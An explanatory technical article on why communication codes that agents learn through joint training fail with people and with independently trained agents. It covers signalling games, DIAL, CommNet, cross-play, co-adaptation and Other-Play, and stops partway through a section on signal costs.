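# Why communication learned under central control fails with people and independently built systems

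## How agents trained together learn to communicate

Emergent communication is a field of artificial intelligence in which software agents develop their own signals. The agents get a task and a channel for sending messages, which mean nothing at first. The messages gain meaning during training, as those that help the team succeed become more likely and the agents that receive them learn to act on them. Researchers have simulated this with small, largely hand-built agents since at least the early 1990s. The current line of work began around 2016, when several groups tried it with deep neural networks.

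Usually one designer picks the agents' networks, sensors, channel and reward, and trains the agents together. Because of this arrangement, called central control, the agents end up with a working code, which is a learned mapping between what an agent observes or intends and the message it sends. After training, an agent has trouble communicating with a person or with a machine from another team, because the other side does not have the code.

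### Two objects and two symbols

Many experiments build on the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees an object and sends a symbol. A receiver, which did not see the object, reads the symbol and picks one object from a set of candidates. If it picks the object the sender saw, both get a reward.

Suppose a sender sees either a ball or a cube and sends a 0 or a 1 to a receiver, which has to pick the same object. Both agents earn 1 if it picks correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Before training, they behave more or less at random and succeed about half the time. But suppose the receiver's random starting weights make it pick the ball 60 per cent of the time when it gets a 1 and 50 per cent of the time when it gets a 0. When the sender sees the ball, it earns 0.6 on average by sending 1 and 0.5 by sending 0. When it sees the cube, it earns 0.4 by sending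 1 and 0.5 by sending 0. Reward pushes the sender towards 1 for the ball and 0 for the cube, and the more consistent the sender becomes, the more the receiver gains by following the symbol. After enough rounds, the pair succeeds every time. Nobody told either agent that 1 means "ball", and different starting weights could have made it mean "cube".

Published versions of the game are larger but work the same way. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), a review of the field's first years, describes a 2017 game in which the objects were photographs from about 500 categories and the message was a single symbol. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017), the sender could write strings of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, and the receiver had to find the right photograph among 128.

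### The formal setting

Most tasks involve more than one message and one guess. The agents move around, see different things and affect one another. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Learning Translations*, write it as

M = (S, A, T, r, Ω, O)

S is the set of states the world can be in. A is the set of joint actions, each made up of one action per agent. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action. The agents share a single team reward, r. Ω is the set of observations each agent can receive, and O determines which of these it receives in a given state. "Partially observable" means that no agent sees the whole state. Each agent i follows a policy πᵢ, a rule that turns its observations into probabilities over its actions. The aim is to find a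 set of policies that maximizes the expected total reward.

To add a message channel, split each agent's actions in two:

Aᵢ = Aᵢᵉ × Aᵢᶜ

The environment actions Aᵢᵉ change the world, while the communicative actions Aᵢᶜ only put symbols from an alphabet Σ in front of other agents. T depends only on the environment actions, so a message doesn't change the world by itself. Sending a message also carries no penalty, so game theorists call this cheap talk. The policy has two corresponding parts: πᵢᶜ maps what the agent observes to the messages it sends, and πᵢᵉ maps what it observes and the messages it receives to an environment action. In the signalling game, the sender uses only πᵢᶜ, the receiver uses only πᵢᵉ, and the game ends after one step.

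This model describes a task. It leaves open how anyone finds good policies for it, and that is where central control comes in.

### A message earns nothing until someone can use it

In the ball-and-cube game, the agents could learn to communicate only because of the receiver's accidental lean. Without it, the receiver picks the ball half the time whatever symbol arrives, so the sender earns 0.5 on average for every symbol and has no reason to prefer one. The receiver can't learn either, because the sender's symbols are still noise. Cope and McBurney call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

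Learning to communicate gets much harder in longer tasks. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) uses a riddle about prisoners and a light bulb. Each day the warden sends one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a switch that controls the bulb. The prisoner may flip the switch, and may announce that everyone has now visited the room. A true announcement earns the team +1 and a false one −1. The bulb is the only channel, so each message is one bit. With four prisoners, the paper's formula gives each agent 4 to the power of 88,572 possible policies. A sender that stumbles on a useful signal will usually get no reward for it, because the prisoner who sees the bulb does not yet know how to respond. Training then makes that signal less likely.

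Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of learning to communicate. In the simpler method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each agent estimates how much reward each action and each message will bring, and adjusts the estimates by trial and error. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the sender also learns from the receiver's error. Neural networks learn by following gradients, which give the direction to change each number in the network to reduce the error. During training, DIAL replaces the one-bit message with a direct connection between the two networks, so the gradient of the receiver's error can pass back to the sender and indicate which way its message should have changed.

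A small example from the paper's appendix makes the difference clear. Agent 1 sees a bit s₁ and sends a one-bit message. Agent 2 sees another bit s₂ and takes a binary action a₂. The reward is

r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a₂)

Until agent 2 makes use of the message, every action it takes is right half the time, so the average reward is zero whichever message agent 1 sends. A learner that relies on average reward therefore cannot distinguish between messages. The DIAL gradient multiplies agent 2's error by agent 2's sensitivity to the message, and both factors depend on what agent 2 saw and did. When the outcome switches from +1 to −1, the sensitivity can change as well, which keeps the corrections from canceling. This requires agent 2's network to respond at least slightly to the message, which random starting weights normally ensure.

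The real task still allows only one bit, so the connection must not carry too much information. In training, DIAL adds random noise to the sender's raw output, m, and squashes the result into the range between 0 and 1. In use, it sends 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise. The noise makes values near the middle of the range unreliable, so the sender learns to push its outputs towards the two ends, where rounding changes them little. Foerster and colleagues found that training did not succeed without the noise.

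DIAL's agents also had the other advantages of central control. They all ran copies of one network, with an index number to tell them apart, so whatever one agent learned, the others had too. They shared a single reward, and the designers had fixed the channel, down to the number of bits. The agents also learned at the same time. This helped, but it also meant that each agent's partner kept changing, and Foerster and colleagues had to stop their agents from learning again from old episodes because the partners in them had since changed.

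With three prisoners, every method reached the best possible policy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL with shared parameters got there first. It learned a code in which the bulb shows whether one or two prisoners have visited so far. With four prisoners, the methods' results differed more, and RIAL agents that did not share parameters did no better than agents with no communication channel. In another game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had four one-bit messages to convey it. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, but RIAL failed to learn.

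### Several agents, one network

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, took the same idea further in the same month. In their system, CommNet, an agent's message is its hidden state, the list of numbers its network has computed so far. At each step agent j combines its own hidden state hⱼ with the average of everyone else's:

cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) × (sum of the hidden states of the other J − 1 agents)

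The same trained module then computes each agent's next hidden state from its hⱼ and cⱼ. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge that when the agents share a reward, there is no difference between each agent having its own controller and the controllers being parts of one larger model that controls all the agents.

CommNet agents did better in tests when they could communicate. One test drew five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each had to pull a different one of five levers, knowing only its own identity. Communicating agents trained on reward pulled an average of 94 per cent of the levers, and those trained on worked solutions 99 per cent. Agents without communication averaged 59 per cent, below the 67 per cent expected from random choice, so they had learned nothing useful. In a simulated traffic junction where each car saw only the squares next to it, communication cut the share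 of runs with a collision from 20.6 to 2.2 per cent for the simplest type of network. On a harder map with four connected junctions, the share fell only slightly, from 26.9 to 22.5 per cent, with a spread of about six points either way.

DIAL drops its direct connection once training ends, but CommNet keeps it, so its agents still exchange raw hidden states after deployment. A car from another manufacturer could receive those numbers over a radio link, but it would have no network that could interpret them.

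### Sending symbols and keeping the gradient

Messages made of discrete symbols look more like language and suit real channels better. But gradients can't pass through them, because the sending network must pick one symbol, and a tiny change in its weights either leaves that choice unchanged or switches it to a different symbol.

One way round this is REINFORCE, an older method that makes a choice more likely when reward followed it and needs no gradient through the choice. It is unbiased, but it is noisy and often slow. The popular alternative is the Gumbel-Softmax, from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Suppose the sender gives symbol i the probability pᵢ. To draw a symbol at random, one can add a random number gᵢ (from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution) to each log pᵢ and take the symbol with the highest total. Jang and colleagues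 keep the random numbers but replace "take the highest" with a smooth version:

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

The result is a blend of all the symbols, with weights that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the weights are. When τ is near zero, almost all the weight is on one symbol, but the gradients vary widely from sample to sample. Raising τ makes the gradients steadier, but at high temperatures the weight is spread almost evenly across the symbols.

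A blend of symbols can carry far more information than a single symbol, so agents that train on blends may come to depend on the extra information. Havrylov and Titov found that success fell by up to 20 per cent when they trained agents on blends and tested them with real symbols. They preferred the "straight-through" variant, which sends the single highest symbol forward and uses the smooth formula only to pass the error back. REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates to converge, but it did better when messages were one symbol long.

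So a message can look like a word even if the sender was trained with error signals passed back through the receiver's network. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that a continuous channel turns the agents into "a single large network", and that a simulation is properly multi-agent when the channel carries symbols and no detailed error signal passes across it. This separation is a matter of degree, since even two agents trained with REINFORCE learn together from the same reward and continually adjust to each other's changes.

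Agents with independent policies and no central training often fail to develop a code. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) used this setup in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, and cite several earlier studies in which such agents often failed to use the channel at all.

### Are the agents communicating?

A rising score is weak evidence that messages have any effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if receiving some message would make it behave differently from receiving none.

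Agents trained together can learn to send informative messages that other agents ignore. Lowe and colleagues trained agents on simple payoff games with a communication channel and found that an agent's messages could reveal its next move yet have no effect on the other agent's behaviour. The signal was a by-product of the task and the network's design. Most of the measures then in use would have missed this because they were based only on the sender's behaviour.

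The causal influence of communication is a measure of how far the receiver's choice of action shifts when researchers substitute each possible message and hold everything else fixed. If the score drops after they cut the channel, that doesn't prove the agents were communicating. As Lazaridou and Baroni point out, the extra network capacity that comes with a channel may have helped the agents learn even if the channel never carried a message.

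### Self-play and cross-play

All the scores so far come from self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself or with the partners it trained beside. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, with no further learning. J(a, b) is the expected reward when agent a sends and agent b receives. If runs 1 and 2 each produced a pair, the self-play scores are J(a₁, b₁) and J(a₂, b₂), and the cross-play score is the average of J(a₁, b₂) and J(a₂, b₁). With more runs, the scores form a grid with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else.

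Suppose one ball-and-cube pair settled on the signal 1 for the ball and another pair settled on 0. Each pair scores 1 in self-play, but agents from different pairs score 0 in cross-play, which is worse than the 0.5 they would get by ignoring each other.

Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, made this grid a standard test, partly as a cheaper substitute for trials with people. It measures zero-shot coordination, which is success with a partner at the first meeting, without any data about that partner. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) sets out the strict version, in which the two sides may agree beforehand on a learning rule but not on details such as the random seeds that start each run.

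A good cross-play score can overstate how well an agent will coordinate with new partners. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes cross-play within one algorithm, where only the seeds differ, from cross-play between algorithms, and warns that the first, which is easier, gives no indication of how an agent will do with partners trained by another method. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) makes the same point about smaller differences between agents. Its grid of pairings for the cooperative game Yokai covers agents with two types of recurrent network and a range of implementation details, with eight seeds of each.

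### Alike or unlike, together or apart

People easily confuse whether two agents are alike in sensors, network, hardware and software with whether one controller trained them together. These are separate properties, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Trained together by one controller | Trained apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Alike** | The cars at CommNet's traffic junction | Two identical warehouse robots from separate training runs |
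| **Unlike** | A drone and a wheeled robot, trained jointly as a rescue team | Two brands of self-driving car; a person and a machine |

The mixed rescue team has to combine a drone's view from above and a rover's view from the ground in one set of messages. This is a real engineering problem, but the controller can keep training the team until it is solved. The identical warehouse robots don't have this problem, but they may still fail completely to communicate, because many codes work equally well and nothing made their two training runs settle on the same one. The agents in the bottom right-hand corner have both problems, and often a third, since agents with different owners may have different goals.

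In many of the settings where machines would have to communicate, nobody can train all of them jointly. For example, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, ask whether a self-driving car could communicate well enough with "another brand of driver AI" to travel in close convoy. No single controller trains both cars. The deployability problem is that a learned code gets its meaning from joint training, which these machines would not have had.

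One response is to keep the controller and expand it. *SANEmerg* (2026), a design for networks of AI agents, has a controller that stores every code its agents have learned, filed by task, environment and combination of agents. The controller can reuse a stored code for a familiar combination, but for a new one the agents have to build a code from scratch before they can start work. This is sensible inside one company's network, but it doesn't help an outsider, who would first have to come under the controller's control and go through training.

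### Common ground, and where the field stands

The stranger lacks what Dafoe and colleagues call common ground, the background knowledge that both sides of an exchange can presume. "With no common ground, all signals will be meaningless," they write, and this holds even when both sides want the same thing and the channel is perfect. Building common ground takes effort, but each later message then takes little. Scuba divers agree on a few hand signs with fixed meanings, while a child spends years learning a language that can express almost anything. Joint training lets machines build common ground, but only with each other. Dafoe and colleagues thought the approach might work well between machines, but saw much work left in "crossing the human-machine barrier" and called common ground between people and machines perhaps the greatest challenge.

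*A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) surveyed 245 papers and concluded that nobody had yet shown an advantage for emergent communication in a real-world task. The experiments were small proofs of concept, mostly navigation and variants of the signalling game. Where researchers compared learned symbols with hand-written message formats or continuous vectors, they used these alternatives as reference points and did not test the strongest versions. Boldt and Mortensen explain that an advantage is hard to show because the task must be too open-ended or changeable for engineers to write the messages by hand, and must also require messages that people can interpret, since otherwise continuous vectors would be enough. Few experiments tested communication with people, and those were also proofs of concept.

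The most recent broad survey, *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), finds much the same weaknesses. Codes that agents learn end to end for reward can be very effective at the task they were trained on, but they break when the team, the task or the conditions of use change. Agents that invent symbols are easier to interpret, but they need training from scratch in a carefully designed environment, and agents from separate training runs have failed to understand one another when first paired. The survey reports that these difficulties have helped turn researchers' interest towards language models, which can already use human language.

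## Why separately trained agents end up with different codes

Two agents that each communicate perfectly with their own partner can still fail with each other, for two reasons. First, the codes are arbitrary, because many work equally well and each training run settles on one by chance. Second, a sender and a receiver that train together co-adapt, meaning they adjust to each other's quirks and come to depend on them. A dictionary between the two codes would fix the first problem but not the second, because an agent that has only dealt with one partner may fail with a new partner that uses the same code.

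### Five meanings and 120 codes

Suppose a sender has k equally likely meanings to convey and k symbols to choose from. It can give the first meaning any of the k symbols, the next meaning any of the remaining k − 1, and so on, so the number of perfect codes is

k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 2 × 1

That makes 2 codes for the ball and the cube, 120 for five meanings and more than 3.6 million for ten, and they all earn full reward. If the symbols are interchangeable at the start, training does not favour any of the codes. As Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, a learning process that arrives at one optimal code is just as likely to arrive at any relabelled version of it next time.

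Now pair a sender from run 1 with a receiver from run 2. When the sender sees meaning m, it sends its own symbol for m. The receiver's code is equally likely to be any of the k! codes, so it attaches that symbol to each of the k meanings with equal probability, and it picks m with probability 1/k. Adding this up over all k meanings gives the number of meanings on which the two agents agree, on average:

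k × (1/k) = 1

On average, the sender and receiver agree on one meaning, whether k is 5 or 5,000, so their success rate is 1/k, the same as if the receiver guessed blindly. For k = 5, the receiver could have any of 120 codes. If the sender's code is fixed, the two agree on no meanings in 44 of them, one meaning in 45, two in 20, three in 10 and all five in 1. (They can't agree on exactly four, because the fifth symbol would then have only the right meaning left.) The chance of total failure is therefore 44/120, or about 37 per cent, and it stays close to that for larger k.

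Bullard and colleagues measured the effect with five goals. A simulated robot signalled the goal with one of 17 movements, some of which took more energy than others. Trained pairs scored 0.95 in self-play and 0.24 in cross-play. A receiver paired with a stranger would have done better, scoring 0.44, by ignoring the robot and always naming the most common goal. When the researchers made the movements take no energy and the goals equally common, even their own method for coordinating with strangers scored only 0.20, the same as random guessing.

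Longer messages increase the number of codes without improving the odds. With three-bit messages there are eight possible messages for the five meanings, and 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 6,720 perfect codes. For any one meaning, two runs pick the same message with probability 1/8. With probability 3/8 the sender's message is one that the receiver never met in training. If the receiver then guesses, it is right one time in five, and the total is

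1/8 + (3/8 × 1/5) = 1/5

The average is the same as before, but the chance that two runs settle on the same code has fallen from 1 in 120 to 1 in 6,720.

Longer messages also make regular codes possible, in which one position gives the colour and another the shape. With two colours, two shapes and two-bit messages, 8 of the 24 perfect codes are regular, because there are two choices for which bit gives the colour, two for what the colour bit means and two for what the shape bit means. Agents from separate runs that both ended up with regular codes would still succeed on one object in four, on average. Regularity helps an outsider who has time to learn the code, since there is less to learn, but it doesn't help at a first meeting.

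### When a dictionary is not enough

Translating between two codes symbol by symbol would recover the lost score if the codes differed only in their arbitrary labels. Chauhan and Bera (2026) tried this in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*. In their simulation, an aircraft sees which of four sectors holds a goal and uses two-bit messages to guide a ground vehicle there. They trained 25 pairs and tested all 600 ways of combining an agent from one run with a partner from another. Success fell from 0.980 in self-play to 0.144 in cross-play, below the 0.242 that a scripted vehicle achieved without messages.

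The best relabelling they could find closed about 17 per cent of that gap, and a scrambled control closed 9 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 77 per cent of the gap remained. The likely reason is that the agents had not settled on the same four meanings. Their symbols carried mixed information about the goal's sector and the direction the vehicle needed to steer, with a little about distance and elapsed time. The k! count assumes that both runs attach symbols to the same list of meanings. In a task that unfolds over time, each run also learns which situations its symbols distinguish, and if two runs divide the situations differently, no symbol-for-symbol dictionary can translate between them. Some of the remaining gap may also come from driving habits that each vehicle learned with its own aircraft.

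### Fitting the partner

Co-adaptation can ruin cross-play even when the code isn't arbitrary. In an example from *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), an agent called Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons to light a numbered bulb. The number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button Alice presses. A second agent, Bob, sees the bulb and names the animal. Bob needs no agreement with Alice, because odd and even always mean the same thing. Yet when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs separately, the agents succeeded with their own partners and failed with others. Each Bob had learned only about the bulbs its own Alice usually lit. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random was right with every partner.

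Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, showed where co-adaptation enters the mathematics of training. In their version of the signalling game, the receiver has to reconstruct the sender's object x from the message m. It gives each possible object a probability ρ(x|m), and the pair's loss is the average of −log ρ(x|m), which is zero if the receiver is always certain and right. Compare it with an ideal receiver that knows the sender's habits exactly. By Bayes' rule, the ideal receiver's probabilities are

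ρ*(x|m) = p(x) π(m|x) / Σₓ′ p(x′) π(m|x′)

Here p(x) is how often object x comes up and π(m|x) is how often the sender sends m for it. Since −log ρ equals −log ρ* + log(ρ*/ρ), the average loss splits into two parts:

L = H(X|M) + E[ D_KL(ρ* ‖ ρ) ]

The information term, H(X|M), is the uncertainty about the object that remains after the message, even for the ideal receiver. It is zero if every message stands for exactly one object. The other part, the co-adaptation term, compares the ideal receiver with the actual one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

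In the ball and cube example, if the sender always sends 1 for the ball and 0 for the cube, the information term is zero. If the receiver then gives the right object a probability of only 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.105, all of it in the co-adaptation term. If the sender sent 1 for both objects, even an ideal receiver could do no better than give each a probability of 0.5, and the information term would be log 2, or about 0.693.

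The receiver can reduce only the co-adaptation term, while the sender can reduce both, so the sender learns to make its messages unambiguous and also to choose messages that this receiver already decodes well. This becomes a problem when the pair trains on a limited set of examples. Rita and colleagues used objects with six attributes of ten values each, which gives a million possible objects, and trained on 4,000 of them. Messages could be up to ten symbols long, from a vocabulary of ten. To measure the two terms, they froze the trained pair and trained a new receiver from scratch on the sender's messages. The new receiver's loss is an estimate of the information term, and any additional loss for the original receiver is co-adaptation.

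The information term soon fell close to zero on both training and new objects, so the senders' messages were unambiguous. The co-adaptation term kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones, which means the sender and receiver were overfitting to the objects they had trained on together. Removing this term from the sender's training lowered accuracy on new objects by 15 points, so a sender needs some pressure to produce messages its receiver can interpret.

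Preventing the receiver from overfitting helped. In one condition, Rita and colleagues replaced the receiver with a fresh one after every update of the sender, and trained each new receiver only until its performance on held-out objects stopped improving. The score for reconstructing new objects rose from 0.58 to 0.95, and the co-adaptation loss on new objects fell from 4.64 to 1.10. The codes also became more regular, with the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ rising from 0.22 to 0.39. Replacing the receiver so often takes a lot of computation. Applying ordinary measures against overfitting to the receiver raised the score to 0.87, while the same kind of measure on the sender helped much less. With photographs of faces and only a hundredth of the training data, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.69, but this gain did not come with more regular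 messages.

These experiments tested communication about new objects, using a new receiver trained on the sender's messages. They did not pair agents from separate training runs. A sender that has not overfitted is easier for a new receiver to learn from, but its symbols are still arbitrary, so a receiver from another run would misread them at first.

### When communities with different codes meet

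*Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes experiments with agents that both send and receive messages. Two agents each saw a random half of a picture of a coloured shape, exchanged binary messages, and then both had to pick the right caption out of ten. Agents that trained together did well, but when an agent played with a copy of itself, success dropped to 10 per cent, which is chance. The pair had developed a separate code for each direction, so neither agent could understand its own messages. Groups of three or more converged on one code because each agent had to communicate with several partners.

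Graesser and colleagues then took two communities of ten that had trained separately, linked some of their members and continued training. The linked agents learned to communicate with the other community first. The others soon followed, although they never played with anyone from the other community. When contact between the communities was twice as frequent as contact within them, a 10 per cent chance of a link between any two agents from different communities led to 42 per cent success between the communities after 200,000 plays. A 20 per cent chance led to 66 per cent success, and more links than that added almost nothing. When contact between the communities was only half as frequent as contact within them, agents that had never met succeeded 52 per cent of the time.

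When two communities merged and one was clearly larger, its code survived almost unchanged, and agents with the smaller community's old code could no longer communicate with the merged group. Communities of nearly equal size produced a mixed code that was simpler than either original, with fewer ways to express the same thing. In a chain of five communities, neighbours understood each other almost as well as members of the same community did, but the communities at the two ends could not communicate at all.

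Contact therefore does fix the mismatch, but through extensive further training in which the agents share a reward and both sides can change. Two companies' robots that meet in a street have no opportunity to train together like this, and a person can't play 200,000 rounds.

### Habits of action in a shared kitchen

The best-known experiment with people involves no messages. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Both cooks see the whole kitchen. They have to coordinate who does what and who gets out of the way, so the result concerns conventions of action. It is relevant to communication because the agents are trained by the same method and fail in the same way.

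Agents trained by self-play in a cooking game played very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a model trained to imitate human players from recorded games between people. The agents had acquired rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot and waited there while their partner filled the bottom one. In another, where the cooks move around a ring, they relied on everyone moving in the same direction and kept colliding with a partner who didn't.

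Carroll and colleagues also recruited 60 people online. An agent trained with a model of human play scored significantly better with them than the self-play agent did (p = 0.01). The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned the agent's habits and worked around them. The analysis excluded some games, many of them with players who mainly tried to obstruct the agent. With those games included, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

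Such habits may be arbitrary conventions or a case of co-adaptation. Carroll and colleagues considered whether their agents just needed experience of more situations, but thought it unlikely. Gessler and colleagues tested this idea six years later. They let agents from different runs play together, collected situations that arose, and started further self-play from them, so no agent trained with a partner from another run.

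| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | More varied starts: self-play | More varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Most of the gap disappeared, so unfamiliar situations had caused most of it. Two kitchens had no gap to begin with, apparently because there are few good ways to play them. A similar lack of options may explain why simulated drivers from five separate runs in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) did about as well with each other as with their own partners.

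More varied experience isn't enough when agents have to exchange hidden information. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens that require this exchange, and *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scores. In one kitchen, the agents' codes were incompatible, with ordinary agents scoring 154 in self-play but −55 in cross-play, and agents with varied starts scoring 156 and −17.

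Chirra and colleagues also found that they could avoid the mismatch by having language models write the agents' policies as programs and improve them using self-play alone. They instructed the models to make the programs work with independently built partners. In the same kitchen, programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra scored 138 in self-play and 137 in cross-play. This result is consistent with the k! argument, which assumes that all codes are equally likely. Unlike networks with random starting weights, runs of one language model start with the same knowledge, so they presumably favor the same choices.

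### Designing a cross-play test

A self-play score cannot reveal either problem. Relabeling the symbols the same way for both sender and receiver doesn't change the score, so all 120 codes for five meanings score 1. Co-adaptation also goes undetected, because agents can raise the score by fitting their partner's quirks. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) notes that when agents coordinate successfully, most studies don't check whether they interpret messages alike.

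A cross-play test has to pair agents whose training differed in some way, and the easiest thing to vary is the random seed. Varying it exposes arbitrary labels if there are enough seeds. Scores tend to cluster according to which conventions are paired, and a handful of runs can miss some of the clusters. The number of pairings also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Chauhan and Bera's 600 pairings come from only 25 independent runs, and they calculated their margins of error from the runs. To address the same problem, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* recommends using each seed in only one pairing, so that a few weak agents don't lower a large share of the scores.

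Network architecture and implementation details can vary too. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* measured how much they matter for Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary choices. Of 22 implementations, 11 produced competent agents. These agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from another, a difference well within the margin of error. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one method in one game.

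Training data should differ as well. Two agents that practised on the same 4,000 objects may have the same blind spots, and a test on those objects would not reveal them. Carroll and colleagues therefore split their recordings of human games in two, using one half to build the training partner and the other to build the test partner.

The most demanding test pairs an agent with partners whose developers had no part in its training. Ideally, several teams would each build an agent from the same written description without seeing one another's work, but few researchers have the resources for this. Chirra and colleagues met this standard only in part. Their programs also worked across families of language models, but the same researchers had written the task description for all of them. For the card game Hanabi, they used a bot that players of the game had built. They warn that a varied set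 of test partners isn't necessarily representative of the partners an agent will really meet. An agent that will work with people should be tested with people, as in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), which used cross-play and imitation players first and then 73 participants in two of the *Overcooked* kitchens.

When testing communication, the results also need to be compared with those of a receiver that gets no message. A score slightly above blind guessing, like that of the simulated robot's partners, can still be lower than the receiver would get by ignoring the sender.

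## Training agents for partners they have not met

A designer who cannot train an agent with its future partners can still prepare it to work with them. Training can discourage arbitrary choices, so that separate runs have fewer ways to differ, or it can supply many kinds of partner, so that the agent learns to adapt. A third approach is to have language models write the agents' programs. The first approach needs a partner built by the same method, the second needs one that resembles the practice partners, and the third needs one that starts from similar knowledge.

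### Other-Play and the lever game

Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected reward, J(π¹, π²). Other-Play, which *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* introduced, changes the partner's half of that expression:

J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

Here φ is a symmetry of the task, meaning a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. For example, if a robot has to reach the middle of an empty square room, swapping "up" and "down" throughout gives the same task. φ(π²) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. All symmetries are equally likely, so an agent scores well only if it can work with a partner that made the arbitrary choices differently.

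Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they earn its payoff, and otherwise they earn nothing. When all ten levers pay 1, they can only guess, and they earn 0.1 on average. If one lever pays 0.9 instead, self-play trains each pair to pull the same one of the nine levers that still pay 1. Agents from separate training runs then match one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average.

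Other-Play can shuffle those nine levers among themselves, but the odd one out always stays where it is. If both agents pull it with probability q, the objective is

0.9q² + (1 − q)² / 9

The expected reward is 0.11 at q = 0 and 0.9 at q = 1, and never exceeds 0.9 in between, so Other-Play chooses the one lever that self-play would avoid. Hu and colleagues ran each method 30 times. Other-Play agents scored 0.9 with both their training partners and new ones, while self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed to coordinate with new partners.

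The change to training is small. In each episode, each agent sees and acts on the task through its own random relabelling. This works with any self-play algorithm, but the designer has to supply the list of symmetries.

For a harder test, Hu and colleagues used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. A player can hint by pointing out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank, and the maximum score is 25. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the researchers used these swaps as the symmetries. They trained 12 agents for each method, using four network designs and three seeds.

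A strong self-play method scored 23.97 in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play, where agents are paired with partners from other training runs. Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. In a version whose agents also learned to predict which cards were playable, it raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. The self-play agents had been using colours as private signals. One hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", which a partner from another run took as "play your second card". Other-Play shuffles the colours, which makes such signals useless, but an agent can still use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

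Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45 and 85 per cent of the games respectively. The gap had been much smaller in cross-play, where agents were paired with others that differed only in their seed. There the self-play agent had scored 20.99, about a point below the Other-Play average.

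### Why free symbols don't help

A Hanabi hint has a meaning before any training starts, since a hint about blue really does point out the blue cards. The symbols in a signalling game have none. Take k meanings and k free symbols that can all trade places without changing the game. Under Other-Play, a symbol reaches the receiver as any of the k symbols with equal probability. Let r(g) be the probability that the receiver names meaning g, averaged over all the symbols. Whatever the sender sends for g, the receiver names g with probability r(g). If g comes up with frequency p(g), the expected success is

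Σ p(g) r(g)

The formula no longer depends on the sender's policy, so the receiver does best by always naming the most common meaning, which succeeds 1/k of the time if all k meanings are equally common. No other training method could do better under these conditions, because strangers have no basis for choosing the same one of the k! codes.

### When signals have different costs

Physical signals are not interchangeable, because some take more effort than others. Suppose three meanings come up with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and three signals cost 0, 1 and 2. Giving the cheapest signal to the most common meaning and the dearest to the rarest has an expected cost of

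(0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 2) = 0.5

The reverse code costs

(0.6 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 1.5

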